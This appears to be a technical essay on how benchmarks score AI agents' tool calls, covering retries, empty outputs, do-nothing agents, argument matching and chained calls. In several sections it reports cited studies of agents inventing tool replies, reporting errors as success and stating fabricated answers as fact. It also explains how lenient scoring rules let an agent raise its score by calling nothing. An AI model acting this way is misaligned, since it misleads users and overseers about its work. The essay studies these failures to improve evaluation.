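Loops also matter in practice. Patel and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 5 could make many independent calls. With JSON, where the model has to write out every call, it made all of them on every test with up to 70 calls, on 75% of tests with 72, and on none with 100. With a script, it succeeded on every test with 72 or 100 calls. A parser that counted each written call once could therefore give the script the lowest recall even though it worked best. In some tests that asked for a summary, such as the three most populous countries in a list, models gave the right answer from memory without making the calls.

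A grader can avoid counting calls by judging the final state of the systems the agent worked on. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) used this method to compare agents that make calls one at a time with agents that write scripts, in simulated workplace systems such as billing, chat and calendars. Only a script's final output goes back to the model, so the calls inside it never appear in the conversation. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 85.7% of tasks with separate calls and 99.2% with scripts, and this comparison doesn't depend on how many calls a loop in a script makes.

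### Retries and failed calls

Suppose the agent's first AddAlarm call fails because the alarm service is down, and its second attempt succeeds. The agent has now made five calls, and F1 is 0.889 if the grader counts the failed one and 1 if it doesn't. Now suppose instead that the call to add the second alarm fails and the agent doesn't try again. Counting the failed call gives an F1 of 1, although the user has only one alarm, and leaving it out gives 0.857. In both cases, leaving out failed calls gives a score closer to what the user gets.

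But leaving out failed calls can hide bad behaviour. An agent that guesses 19 wrong passwords before GetUserToken works, and then does the rest of the task correctly, gets a perfect score. If the failures count, its F1 is 0.30. Pydantic's defaults are a sensible compromise, leaving failed calls out of the comparison with the reference but including them when checking whether the agent stayed within a maximum number of calls. These rules only recognise failures that the software marks as errors, so a function that runs normally and returns the message "failed" would still count as a success.

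Gupta and colleagues' definition for API-Bank counts every call the agent made, with no exception for failures. Read literally, it lowers the precision of an agent that corrects its mistakes, as they designed CodeNav's agent to do. On API-Bank, precision was lower than recall in both conditions, and retries may be part of the reason. On m&m's, the code-use agent's precision (88.0) was higher than its recall (78.2). Those scores came from a cleaned-up summary of the agent's solution, which can leave out failed attempts. The agent was also told that tasks typically need one to three calls, which may have discouraged extra ones.

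Zhou and colleagues removed failed and redundant calls from their references, but they calculate precision over all the calls the agent made. An agent that fails once and then succeeds on a retry therefore gets credit for the match but loses some precision. Some of GPT-5 Mini's extra calls may have been such retries.

A scorer needs more than function names to tell a sensible retry from a pointless one. *ASTRA* (2026), which generates training data for agents, has a language model judge each call, with access to the arguments and results as well as the names. The judge scores a call 1 if necessary and 0 if redundant. Redundant calls include invalid retries, calls with incorrect parameters and calls that fetch information the agent already has.

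### When the agent has to report its own calls

On m&m's, the grader takes the calls from the summary that CodeNav's agent writes at the end, so the agent partly determines the data it is scored on. With GPT-3.5, runs often failed because the summary was poor. F1 was 22.96, with precision of 54.4 and recall of only 15.8, compared with an F1 of 80.6 for GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues suggested that better prompts might help.

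So the score of 22.96 combines at least two abilities. In some runs, GPT-3.5 presumably didn't find or use the right functions. In others, it may have used them but left them out of the summary. The published figures don't separate the two, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 chose the right functions only about a quarter as well as GPT-4.

The same doubt applies to the open models in that experiment. Mixtral 8x22B had an F1 of 67.9 and Qwen1.5-110B had an F1 of 48.8, mainly because of low recall. Gupta and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' searches had failed, but an incomplete summary would also lower recall. A log of the functions that ran would have shown which explanation was correct.

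If there is no usable summary, the grader has an empty list, just as it would if the agent had called nothing. AuditKIT leaves a run unscored when the record of its tool calls is unavailable, so missing data doesn't become a zero. Doing the same for CodeNav's agent would be too generous, because writing the summary was part of its job and the score would cover only the runs in which it produced a usable one. Reporting the number of runs without a usable summary next to the F1 would be more informative than either choice.

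## What score does an agent get when it calls nothing?

A list of calls can be empty because something went wrong, or because the agent correctly decided that no function was needed. Either way, the arithmetic breaks down. Precision is 0/0 if the agent made no calls, and recall is 0/0 if there are no reference calls. There are three cases:

| Case | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls nothing, but the task needed calls | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |
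| The agent calls something, but the task needed no calls | 0 | 0/0 | 0 |
| The agent calls nothing, and the task needed no calls | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

The F1 column comes from the short formula, 2M/(A + G), which has a zero denominator only if both lists are empty.

### When the task needed calls

An agent that does nothing in the alarm task has no matches, so its F1 is 0/(0 + 4), or 0. The harmonic mean gives the same answer whatever precision the grader assigns. If precision is 1, multiplying it by a recall of 0 gives 0, so F1 is 0. If precision is 0, precision and recall add up to 0, and CodeNav's rule for that case sets F1 to 0. Gupta and colleagues give an empty output zero precision, which therefore affects their precision column but not their F1.

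The handling of empty outputs can change average precision a lot. Suppose an agent makes no calls on 10 of 100 tasks and has a mean precision of 0.9 on the other 90. Its average precision is 0.81 if the empty outputs count as 0, 0.91 if they count as 1, and 0.90 if the grader excludes them. For comparison, CodeNav's two conditions differed by 2.6 points of precision on API-Bank.

If an empty output counts as a precision of 1, an agent can raise its average precision by calling nothing whenever it is unsure. If it counts as 0, an average precision of 0.81 could come from either an agent that makes wrong calls or one that sometimes makes none. Leaving empty outputs out of the average keeps the usual meaning of precision, but precision and recall then cover different sets of tasks.

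The choice does affect F1 if a benchmark computes it as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. If the agent's recall is also 0.9 on the 90 tasks, its average recall is 0.81, and F1 is 0.81, 0.857 or 0.853 under the same three rules.

If a task needs no function calls and the agent makes one anyway, precision is 0, so F1 is 0 whatever value the grader gives to recall. The score is the same whether the agent makes one needless call or fifty, and whether it checks today's date or deletes a meeting.

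### When the task needed no calls

A no-call task is one in which the agent should call no function. The user might ask for an alarm without giving a time, so the agent has to ask for one first, or might want something that none of the functions can do. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, reports results on the ToolSandbox benchmark, which includes deliberately unsolvable tasks where the agent should ask instead of acting.

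When an agent correctly calls nothing, the grader's convention determines its F1. The table compares three agents on a hypothetical benchmark with 80 tasks that need calls and 20 that don't. The careful and careless agents both average an F1 of 0.9 on the 80 tasks, but the careless one makes a needless call on each of the other 20. The do-nothing agent never calls anything.

| Rule when both lists are empty | Careful agent | Careless agent | Do-nothing agent |
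|---|---|---|---|
| F1 is 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| F1 is 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| The grader drops the task | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

Setting F1 to 0 is the worst of these rules, because the careful agent gets no credit for making no calls when none are needed. Dropping the task gives the two agents different scores, but the careful agent's average then covers 80 tasks and the careless agent's covers 100. Removing all no-call tasks in advance gives both agents a score of 0.90.

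Setting F1 to 1 when both lists are empty is the most consistent rule, since any other pair of identical lists also scores 1. But an agent that never calls a function then gets a score equal to the share of tasks that need no calls. This is tolerable if the benchmark's creators publish that share, because readers can then see how much of a score an agent could get by calling nothing.

A pooled average mostly avoids the problem. A task with two empty lists adds nothing to the matches, the calls made or the reference calls, so it doesn't change pooled F1. Needless calls still lower the score, but often only slightly. If the 80 tasks have 320 reference calls and the agent makes 320 calls with 288 matches, pooled F1 is 0.90. Twenty needless calls on the no-call tasks lower it to 0.87, but lower the per-task average from 0.92 to 0.72.

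### Why the problem does not arise in CodeNav

Gupta and colleagues kept only the API-Bank dialogues that still needed at least one call, so the reference list is never empty. They also told the agent in its instructions that "Everything can be solved by calling APIs", which is true of the remaining dialogues but would be bad advice on a task that needs no call.

The filter removed 28 of the 214 dialogues. If they had stayed in and the code-use agent had correctly made no calls in any of them, its F1 of 85.3 would have become 74.1 with a score of 0 for each, or 87.2 with a score of 1. That range is more than four times the gap between the two conditions. Leaving these dialogues out was sensible for this comparison, but it means CodeNav's score on API-Bank gives no evidence about whether the agent correctly refrains from calling functions when none is needed.

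### Conventions in three other papers

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted seven public benchmarks to a common format and scored them all the same way. If a model makes fewer calls than the reference, the grader pads its list with nulls, which count as wrong. A model that makes two correct calls where the reference has four therefore gets a "Flexible Precision" of 0.5, while its ordinary precision would be 1. Missing calls lower the score as well as extra ones, so it isn't comparable with precision in other papers.

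Liang and colleagues' definitions conflict on how to score a model that correctly calls nothing. Their "Strict Precision" is 1 if the predicted and expected lists of tools have the same length and every predicted name matches. Two empty lists satisfy that formula, but an accompanying note gives a score of 0 whenever the model invokes no tools. A 0 is fair when the task needed calls, but anyone who reimplements the score for a benchmark with no-call tasks would have to choose between the formula and the note.

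Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, trained small language models to use a calculator for mathematics problems. To avoid dividing by zero, they calculate precision and recall with a denominator of at least one, so both are 0 when a problem needs no calculator and the model doesn't use one. Their training reward, by contrast, gives the model full credit for tool use in this case, and 0.8 if it uses the calculator unnecessarily.

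The published averages suggest that this inconsistency did little harm. Before training, Falcon-H1R-7B solved 77.4% of the problems, but its tool precision and average tool reward were both 0.00. A single call on a problem that needed the calculator would have earned a reward of at least 0.2, so the model must have made almost no calls, and its precision is zero by convention, not because of wrong calls. The reward is at least 0.8 on every problem that doesn't need the calculator, so an average of 0.00 implies that the test set contained almost no such problems.

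*ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a method for planning tool use, uses the opposite rule for one of its scores. Its link F1 compares the data links in a plan with those in the reference plan, where a link means that one call uses another call's result. The score is 1 if neither plan has any links. This is reasonable for a task whose calls are independent, but when the reference has no links, a plan with one wrong tool or no calls at all also scores 1.

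The rule may explain an odd pattern in their results. On the ToolAlpaca benchmark, the planning method ToolNet had a link F1 of 51.0 but a tool-name F1 of only 30.4. One would normally expect the link score to be lower, because it is hard to connect the right tools without choosing them. Many of ToolNet's points for links probably came from tasks that had no links.

### Scoring no-call tasks separately

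The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the decision whether to use a tool at all as a separate aspect of correctness. One way to score that decision is to count "no call" as an answer. In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) trained models to output either a function call or a special tag meaning no call is needed, and computed precision and recall for the tag as if it were another tool. The tag also lets a grader distinguish a decision not to call anything from a crash or unreadable output.

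They tested several versions of Fanar, an Arabic language model, on 1,000 Arabic requests that needed one of eight custom tools and 1,000 that needed no call:

| Version of the model | Recall when a call was needed | Recall when no call was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained on English tool calls | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Instruction-tuned model, trained on English tool calls | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-tuned model, trained on English and Arabic tool calls | 0.86 | 0.89 |

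The first two versions have almost the same average recall, 0.815 and 0.80, but the base model often fails to make a needed call, while the instruction-tuned model trained on English calls often makes calls when it should make none. A developer would need to know which error to expect, since a missed look-up and an unwanted deletion have very different consequences.

Precision doesn't distinguish between the versions on the no-call requests. Ersoy and colleagues report it as 1.00 for every version, because every "no call" answer is correct when no request in the test set needs a call.

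The BFCL leaderboard also has a separate "relevance" score. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues, 2024) describes it, as it stood then, as the ability to recognise that none of the available functions suits the request. In June 2024, a GPT-4 model scored 91.2 on a check of function names and arguments but only 70.4 on relevance, while Mistral Medium scored 83.8 and 88.3. These models are long out of date, but the figures show that a model that is better at writing calls isn't necessarily better at recognising when to make none.

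The names of these scores have since changed, so older tables are easy to misread. According to *LoopTool* (2025), a paper on training models to call tools, version 3 of BFCL uses "irrelevance" for the share of cases in which the model correctly makes no call. "Relevance" now means the share in which it makes a fitting call, even if the argument values are wrong. A model that never calls anything would score 100% on irrelevance and 0% on relevance, so a reader can identify it by checking both scores. *Agent-Reflex* still reports irrelevance as a separate category for version 4.

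### The do-nothing agent on τ-bench

An outcome score can have the same weakness. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customers who contact an airline or a shop. The agent has to follow company policy and can call functions to change the company's records. The grader then compares the final database with the correct one.

Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow the customer to change. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the one it started with. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 6.0% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% they cite for an agent based on GPT-4o. When a task requires no change and the agent makes none, checking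 the outcome is like comparing two empty lists of calls.

Many capable models have scored below the do-nothing agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks with the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 54%. At least seven models scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at 30% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. These models must have failed some tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing, presumably by making changes they shouldn't have made.

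This also means that subtracting 38 points doesn't correct the scores. On 50 tasks, 38% is 19 tasks, which leaves 31 that required the agent to do something. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks. Its success rate on those 31 could be anywhere from 26% (8 tasks), if it also passed all 19 of the others, to 87% (27 tasks), if it passed none of them. Separate scores for the two groups would show the actual rate.

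An agent has to look up the booking to find out that a ticket can't be changed, but the look-up doesn't alter the database. An outcome score that checks only the database is therefore the same whether or not the agent looked up the booking. A name-only score could identify an agent that calls nothing, because the agent's recall is 0 if the reference calls include the look-up.

In τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark used in these tests, a run succeeds only if the final database and any required communications match the specification, according to *Divergent Paths* (2026). A silent agent fails any task that requires it to tell the customer something, but it can still pass a task that requires no communication and no change to the database.

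The next version, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026). The revisions changed the customers' instructions or the reference actions, but not the airline's policies. Two of the tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause. In one, the agent may now use a workaround to help the customer, and in the other it must refuse. If the grader checks only the database, an agent that does nothing would presumably fail the first and pass the second. The 38% figure therefore applies to the original tasks, and the do-nothing agent needs to be rerun on the revised ones.

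## How many wrong arguments pass as correct calls?

A name-only score counts a call to the right function as correct even if its arguments are wrong. In recent tests, the share of correctly named calls whose arguments failed a check ranged from about 5% to almost 80%. That range reflects both real differences between models and tasks and differences in how strictly the graders compared arguments.

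### Five kinds of argument error

| Error | Example | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing argument | The agent calls AddAlarm without a time | The function returns an error, unless the argument is optional |
| Invented argument | It adds repeat='daily', which AddAlarm doesn't have | The function returns an error, unless the software ignores unknown arguments |
| Wrong type or format | It gives the time as 'half past six' | The function returns an error, unless the software can convert the value |
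| Valid but wrong value | It sets the alarm for 18:30, not 6:30 | The call runs silently |
| Right value in the wrong slot | It moves money between the user's two accounts but swaps the account numbers | The call runs silently |

A wrong argument name, such as alarm_time, combines the first two errors, because the function receives an argument it doesn't accept and lacks one it needs. A call with two swapped values runs without an error only if each value is valid for the other argument. If the agent swapped the token and the time in AddAlarm, the call would fail, because the token isn't a valid time.

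Silent errors are more dangerous because no error message prompts the agent to correct the call. Missing arguments can be silent too. If a user wants a hotel that takes dogs and the agent leaves out an optional pet filter, the search still runs and returns hotels.

The common argument errors differ between tests. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of how to detect bad tool calls, most models regularly gave wrong values and wrong types. On one set of simple Python tasks, wrong values were the consistent problem for most models, but Llama-3.1-8B also made many type errors. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) reports that wrong argument names are prominent on HammerBench, a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks.

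Checking calls against the schema catches few of the silent errors. Arora and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on 100 BFCL questions that required a choice among several tools. Every call it made fitted the schema, but it made the right call with acceptable arguments on only 93% of the questions. On questions that needed several different calls at once, 98.9% of calls fitted the schema and 80% of questions were fully correct. Some of those failures were wrong or missing calls, so the gap is an upper limit on the failures caused by bad arguments.

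### One set of plans, scored at several levels

The m&m's benchmark shows this problem most clearly, because Ma and colleagues scored the same plans in many ways. Most of its 882 tasks need three tools. The 33 available tools are 13 machine-learning models, 11 image-processing functions and 9 public web services. To create a task, the researchers chained tools whose inputs and outputs fit, took a real input such as a photo from an existing dataset, and had GPT-4 write a request that the chain would fulfil. A program wrote the reference plan with all its arguments, GPT-4 reworded some of its text prompts to suit the request, and three people checked the result.

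The experiments covered ten language models, although the main results table lists nine. The figures below are for a GPT-4 model from January 2024. It wrote each plan in one go, as JSON, and got an error message only if the software couldn't parse the plan.

| What the score checks | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| Tool names (F1) | 88.5 |
| Argument names (F1) | 89.8 |
| Argument values, by exact match (F1) | 51.0 |
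| The plan runs without an error | 97.7% |
| All tool names are right and in order | 70.6% |
| All tool names and argument names are right | 70.6% |
| All names and values are right, by exact match | about 15% |
| The same, with a more lenient test for text values | 41–43% |
| Similarity of the final output to the reference output (210 tasks) | 60.5 |
| People judge the final output correct (85 tasks) | 70.0% |

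Almost every plan ran, but this is weak evidence that the arguments were right because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the pass rate measures only whether a plan can run. The share of fully correct plans was 70.6% with or without a check of argument names, so whenever GPT-4 got all the tools right, it also got the argument names right. Any argument errors in those plans were in the values.

The F1 for argument names is slightly higher than the F1 for tool names. This is unexpected because, by the paper's definition, an argument name matches only if the tool is also right. The software may count each argument separately or average the two scores differently. Either way, the figures don't mean that GPT-4 was better at naming arguments than at naming tools.

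The last two rows come from smaller sets of tasks, chosen because their reference plans gave reasonable results. The 60.5 is an average similarity between outputs, not the share of tasks GPT-4 completed. It also can't be compared directly with the 70.6%, which covers all 882 tasks.

### When name scores and other scores disagree

Ma and colleagues also tested whether feedback helps a model improve its plan. Some feedback came from a verifier, which checked whether each tool existed, whether it could take the previous tool's output, and whether the argument names were right. The model could also get the output or error message from running the plan.

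Feedback greatly raised the weaker models' pass rates. With the verifier, Llama-2-70B's pass rate rose from 31.5% to 71.3% and its argument-name F1 rose by 13 points, but its tool F1 fell by 0.4 points. Llama-2-13B's pass rate rose by 30 points, while its tool F1 fell by 3.5 points. The models sometimes replaced or removed correct tools, even though the feedback included instructions to fix only the faulty part of the plan.

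A higher pass rate doesn't prove that the plans became more useful, because a wrong plan can run without errors. But for most models, the similarity between the final and reference outputs also improved, by more than 10% in the best case. GPT-4 was an exception when the feedback came from running the plan. For the weaker models, a developer who looked only at tool F1 would probably have rejected a useful change.

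The format of the plan had a similar effect. All models except Llama-2-7B had tool F1 scores that differed by less than three points between JSON and Python. Their pass rates were much lower with Python, often because the code failed to read the output of an earlier tool. The final outputs were also worse with Python, where GPT-4's average similarity was 54.5, compared with 60.5 for JSON, and Gemini Pro's was 34.3, compared with 44.3. When people judged the outputs, GPT-4 scored 70% with JSON and 61% with Python.

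Tool F1 did agree with the other scores that models did worse when they planned one step at a time than when they wrote the whole plan at once. This was because they tended to stop as soon as a step succeeded and leave out the remaining tools. GPT-4's share of plans with all the right tools fell to 61.7%, and its average output similarity fell to 50.9. A name-only score can detect missing tools because they change the list of names.

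These models are now old, and the preference for JSON may not apply to current ones. Patel and colleagues compared JSON with scripts in tests that checked arguments. The three GPT-5.6 models scored 4.2 to 10.6 points higher with scripts, and five Anthropic models, up to Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0 to 6.5 points higher. However, those tests used stand-in functions, so they provide little evidence about the main error on m&m's, which was failing to pass a result from one tool to the next.

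### Newer tests of names and arguments

Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, scored the same calls twice, once for the function name alone and once for the name with all its arguments. Each model did 300 BFCL tasks, and three of the models also did 294 tasks from Seal-Tools, another tool-use benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct calls:

| Model | BFCL, name | BFCL, name and arguments | Seal-Tools, name | Seal-Tools, name and arguments |
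|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.3 | 27.7 | 89.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3 | 66.7 | 92.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 | 77.3 | 94.2 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.3 | 71.7 | not tested | not tested |

All the name scores are between 89% and 95%, but the scores with arguments range from 19% to 84%. On BFCL, Qwen3-8B scores only two points higher than Qwen2.5-1.5B on names, but 44 points higher when arguments are included. On Seal-Tools, 78% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correctly named calls had at least one wrong argument, compared with 10% for Llama-3.1-8B.

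In another of Chen's experiments, the software wrote the correct function name for the model, which then only had to fill in the arguments. This guaranteed a name score of 100%, but the share of fully correct BFCL calls, averaged over the first three models in the table, fell from 57% to 41%. Having to start the call in an unfamiliar format made the models lose more correct calls through wrong arguments than they gained from having the right name.

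These are all small open models. Liang and colleagues tested larger and more recent ones on their combined benchmark, with 20 tools to choose from in each task. They used versions without explicit reasoning or turned it off where they could, so the models may do better in normal use. Their lenient test also accepts arguments whose text is sufficiently similar to the reference. The figures are percentages, and missing calls count as wrong:

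| Model | Tasks | Right name | Right name, exact arguments | Right name, similar arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | One call | 50.9 | 23.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | One call | 68.3 | 25.2 | 46.3 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | One call | 58.8 | 24.9 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Several calls | 58.2 | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Several calls | 83.6 | 69.3 | 78.5 |
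| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Several calls | 89.6 | 74.1 | 84.1 |

On tasks with one call, 54% to 63% of the correctly named calls failed the exact test, and 23% to 32% failed the lenient one. On tasks with several calls, about 16% failed the exact test and 5% or 6% failed the lenient one. Models are unlikely to find it so much harder to fill in the arguments of a single call than those of several.

The mix of datasets is a likelier explanation. About 70% of the test conversations come from HammerBench, and all of those are single requests from a user. Liang and colleagues also published averages that give each of the seven source datasets equal weight, though not for the three models above. On tasks with one call, the original Qwen3-8B chose the right name 67% of the time in the ordinary average and 72% in the equally weighted one. Its score with exact arguments rose much more, from 20% to 42%.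 HammerBench's arguments may be harder to get right, or its reference values may be worded in ways that models rarely reproduce exactly, but we can't tell which from the averages.

Scores from 2024 have the same gap. On six test sets, Abdelaziz and colleagues found that Cohere's Command-R averaged an F1 of 0.88 for function names and 0.62 for arguments. On the easier part of API-Bank, it scored 0.93 for names and 0.76 for arguments. Name scores also exaggerated the differences between some models. IBM's Granite model was 14 points ahead of a smaller model, Functionary, on names but only 4 on arguments. The gap between name and argument scores can be smaller for a strong model. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), GPT-4o had an F1 of 89.0 for choosing tools and 81.6 for calling them.

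### Exact matching rejects good arguments

Correct arguments can score low when they must match the reference exactly. On the m&m's benchmark, about 15% of GPT-4's plans matched exactly. That rose to 41–43% when Ma and colleagues accepted any text that entails the reference text, meaning that the reference must be true whenever the accepted text is. If the lenient test is right, exact matching rejected almost two-thirds of the good plans.

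This is a serious objection to scoring argument values by exact match, and it makes the argument-value F1 of 51.0 hard to interpret. But the name-only score still misses many wrong arguments. Even under the lenient test, about 40% of the plans with the right tools and argument names failed because of their values.

An entailment check can also pass wrong arguments and reject acceptable ones. Suppose the reference prompt for an image generator is "a shark". The prompt "a shark attacking a swimmer" entails it and would pass, even if the user wanted a picture for a children's book. If the reference is "a child-friendly book cover image of a shark", the prompt "a friendly cartoon shark for young readers" might fail, because it doesn't mention a book cover.

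### Other ways to compare arguments

A grader can remove differences in format before comparing values. Liang and colleagues convert dates to a single format, treat the text "40.7128" as equal to the number, and ignore capital letters, punctuation, spaces and articles. This takes little work and prevents many false rejections, but it can also hide real errors. For example, a password with the wrong capital letters would match the reference, although the login would fail.

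Converting formats doesn't help when benchmarks differ on the right value. If a user says "tomorrow", the correct value is the actual date in ACEBench but the relative expression in HammerBench. Liang and colleagues dealt with this by removing every tool whose schema mentions dates or times. AddAlarm would be among them, so their scores don't cover mistakes like setting an alarm for 18:30.

BFCL gives the grader a list of accepted values for each argument. A list for a city might contain "New York", "New York City" and "NYC". This works well when there are only a few good answers, but a model that writes "New York, NY" still fails if the list omits it. Some arguments, such as the text of an email, have too many acceptable wordings to list.

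Partial matching avoids some false rejections by checking only the arguments in the reference. In the "subset" mode of Arora and colleagues' AuditKIT, a call passes if it includes every reference argument, even if it adds others. Ignoring the extra arguments is sensible when they only state default settings. But a call also passes if the reference sends an email to one colleague and the agent copies in the whole company.

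Text similarity can handle free text. The lenient test by Liang and colleagues uses ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and accepts scores of 0.7 or more. Suppose the reference email is "The budget review is off". The usual form of ROUGE-L gives these scores:

| Agent's email | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We have cancelled the budget review" | 0.55 | Rejected, though it means the same |
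| "The budget review is not off" | 0.91 | Accepted, though it means the opposite |

Numbers have the same problem. If the software splits timestamps at punctuation, "2023-05-09 06:30:00" and "2023-05-09 18:30:00" share five of their six parts and score 0.83, so an alarm set for the wrong time would pass.

For free text, a language model acting as a judge can treat "cancelled" and "off" as equivalent, but its verdicts still need checking against people's. Arora and colleagues had a small Llama model judge two other models' answers to 100 questions about a company's annual report. It gave them average scores of 0.83 and 0.87, while a simple check of the first number in each answer gave 0.38 and 0.41. The simple check would treat "$26.97 billion" and "26,974 million" as different, so the judge may have been more accurate, but nobody had compared its verdicts with human ones. Arora and colleagues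 also warn that a judge may favour models from its own family. And unless the judge can see the reference or the user's records, it cannot check whether a plausible account number belongs to the right person.

A grader can avoid comparing wording by running both calls and comparing what they return, as BFCL does for some tasks. This depends on the functions working, and Abdelaziz and colleagues found that BFCL's results for live web services were brittle because the services were sometimes unavailable or limited the number of calls. It also works poorly when a function returns only "success", as AddAlarm does for any valid time, unless the grader checks the alarm itself.

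Each method fails on different arguments, so a benchmark can choose a method for each type of argument. The grader can convert times, account numbers and tokens to a common format and require an exact match, and it can check cities against a list of accepted names. Only free text needs a judge. API-Bank's evaluator already has a separate rule for each function. Someone has to write those rules, but only once per function, because they apply to every model and run.

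## What does the score miss between one call and the next?

Some arguments come from the result of an earlier call, and a call is right only if the agent passes on the right result. In the alarm task, every call after GetUserToken needs the token it returns. Suppose tokens expire and the conversation still contains one from the day before. The agent gets a new token, uses it for both alarms, and then passes the old one to DeleteMeeting, so the deletion fails.

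The function names match the reference, in the same order, so CodeNav's score is 1, and so is any score that takes order into account. A grader that leaves out failed calls would give an F1 of 0.857, but only because the software reported an error. If the old token were still valid and belonged to Ana Ruiz, the call could delete the meeting from her calendar and return "success", and F1 would be 1 whether or not the grader left out failed calls.

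*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes a solution as a set of calls plus the links that pass results between them. In the alarm task, a name-only score covers the four calls but leaves out the three links, all of which start at GetUserToken.

Many tests don't require a model to use the result of one call in another. Popescu and colleagues point out that the calls in BFCL's single-turn categories are independent of each other, and that most API-Bank tasks in their tests need only one call. A high score on such tasks is not evidence that a model can pass results between calls.

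### Failures that leave the names unchanged

Each of these runs of the alarm task has the same four function names as the reference:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent ignores a result | It gets a new token but passes an old one to DeleteMeeting |
| It misreads a result | It swaps two characters when it copies the token |
| It invents a result | It writes "success" itself without waiting for DeleteMeeting's reply |
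| It treats an error as success | The second AddAlarm call returns an error and the agent reports that both alarms are set |
| It accepts a wrong but plausible result | A faulty login service returns another user's token, and the agent uses it three times |
| It makes a call before the input exists | It requests all four calls at once, with a made-up token in the last three |

Ignoring a result may be much more common than misreading one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 300 runs in which agents ignored an available result or didn't share it, and only 14 in which they misread one. Those agents worked in groups, though, so some of the 300 may be failures to share a result, which can't happen with a single agent.

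In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), a model that was debugging Python code called a tool and then invented the tool's reply, repeating "The tool has completed" until its output became incoherent. In *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), a GPT-5.6 model needed two earlier answers for its next step, but only one was still in its input. It answered 3090 instead of the correct 6392, without mentioning the missing one.

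An agent can also use a valid value that refers to the wrong thing. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In "binding drift", the agent starts with the right person, account or ticket and later switches to another by mistake. For example, if the user has two budget reviews on Tuesday, the agent might look up one and delete the other. In "error propagation", the agent picks the wrong one at the start and uses it in every later step.

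Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how four agents handle faulty results by making tools fail during 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs, agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases and stated a made-up answer as fact in 6% to 26%. The usual cause of the made-up answers was "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts the faulty data without retrying or mentioning a problem. Because the faults were deliberate, these figures don't measure how often agents make things up in ordinary use.

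An agent that silently accepts a bad result can still match the reference names exactly, while one that retries loses precision for the extra call. The score ignores the tools' results, which contain the information needed to catch the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checked these results and told the agent what to correct, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

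An agent can also make the reverse mistake and treat a success as a failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. If AddAlarm sets the alarm but times out, an agent that tries again may create a duplicate. The paper's remedy is to check whether the alarm exists before trying again. Under CodeNav's counting rule, the retry and the check get the same F1, 0.889, because each is one call beyond those on the reference list.

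### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task needs five calls, each depending on the one before. The agent always chooses the right functions, and each call has the right arguments with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All five calls are then right in about 59% of runs (0.9⁵), but the name-only F1 is 1 in every run.

The gap grows with the length of the chain:

| Chance that a call has the right arguments | 5 calls all right | 10 calls all right | 20 calls all right |
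|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because some tasks are harder than others. With five calls per run and 90% of calls right, 90% of runs would be fully right if all the errors fell in the same tenth of runs, but only 50% would be if no run had more than one error.

The calculation also leaves out recovery. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors before they matter has an effective success rate of 0.95 per call, which raises the figure for five calls from 59% to 77%. Some wrong arguments are also harmless, so a task can succeed despite a wrong call.

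An error in one call can also cause errors in later calls. *Dude, Where's My State?* identifies these "cascade errors" by redoing a step with the agent's own earlier answers. If this reproduces the agent's answer and one of those earlier answers was wrong, the step itself was sound and the error came from the earlier answer. If every call after the first error in the five-call example is also wrong, the share of fully right runs stays at 59%, because those runs contain no errors to spread. But the average share of right calls falls from 90% to 74%, so a score for individual calls would make the agent look worse at filling in arguments than it is.

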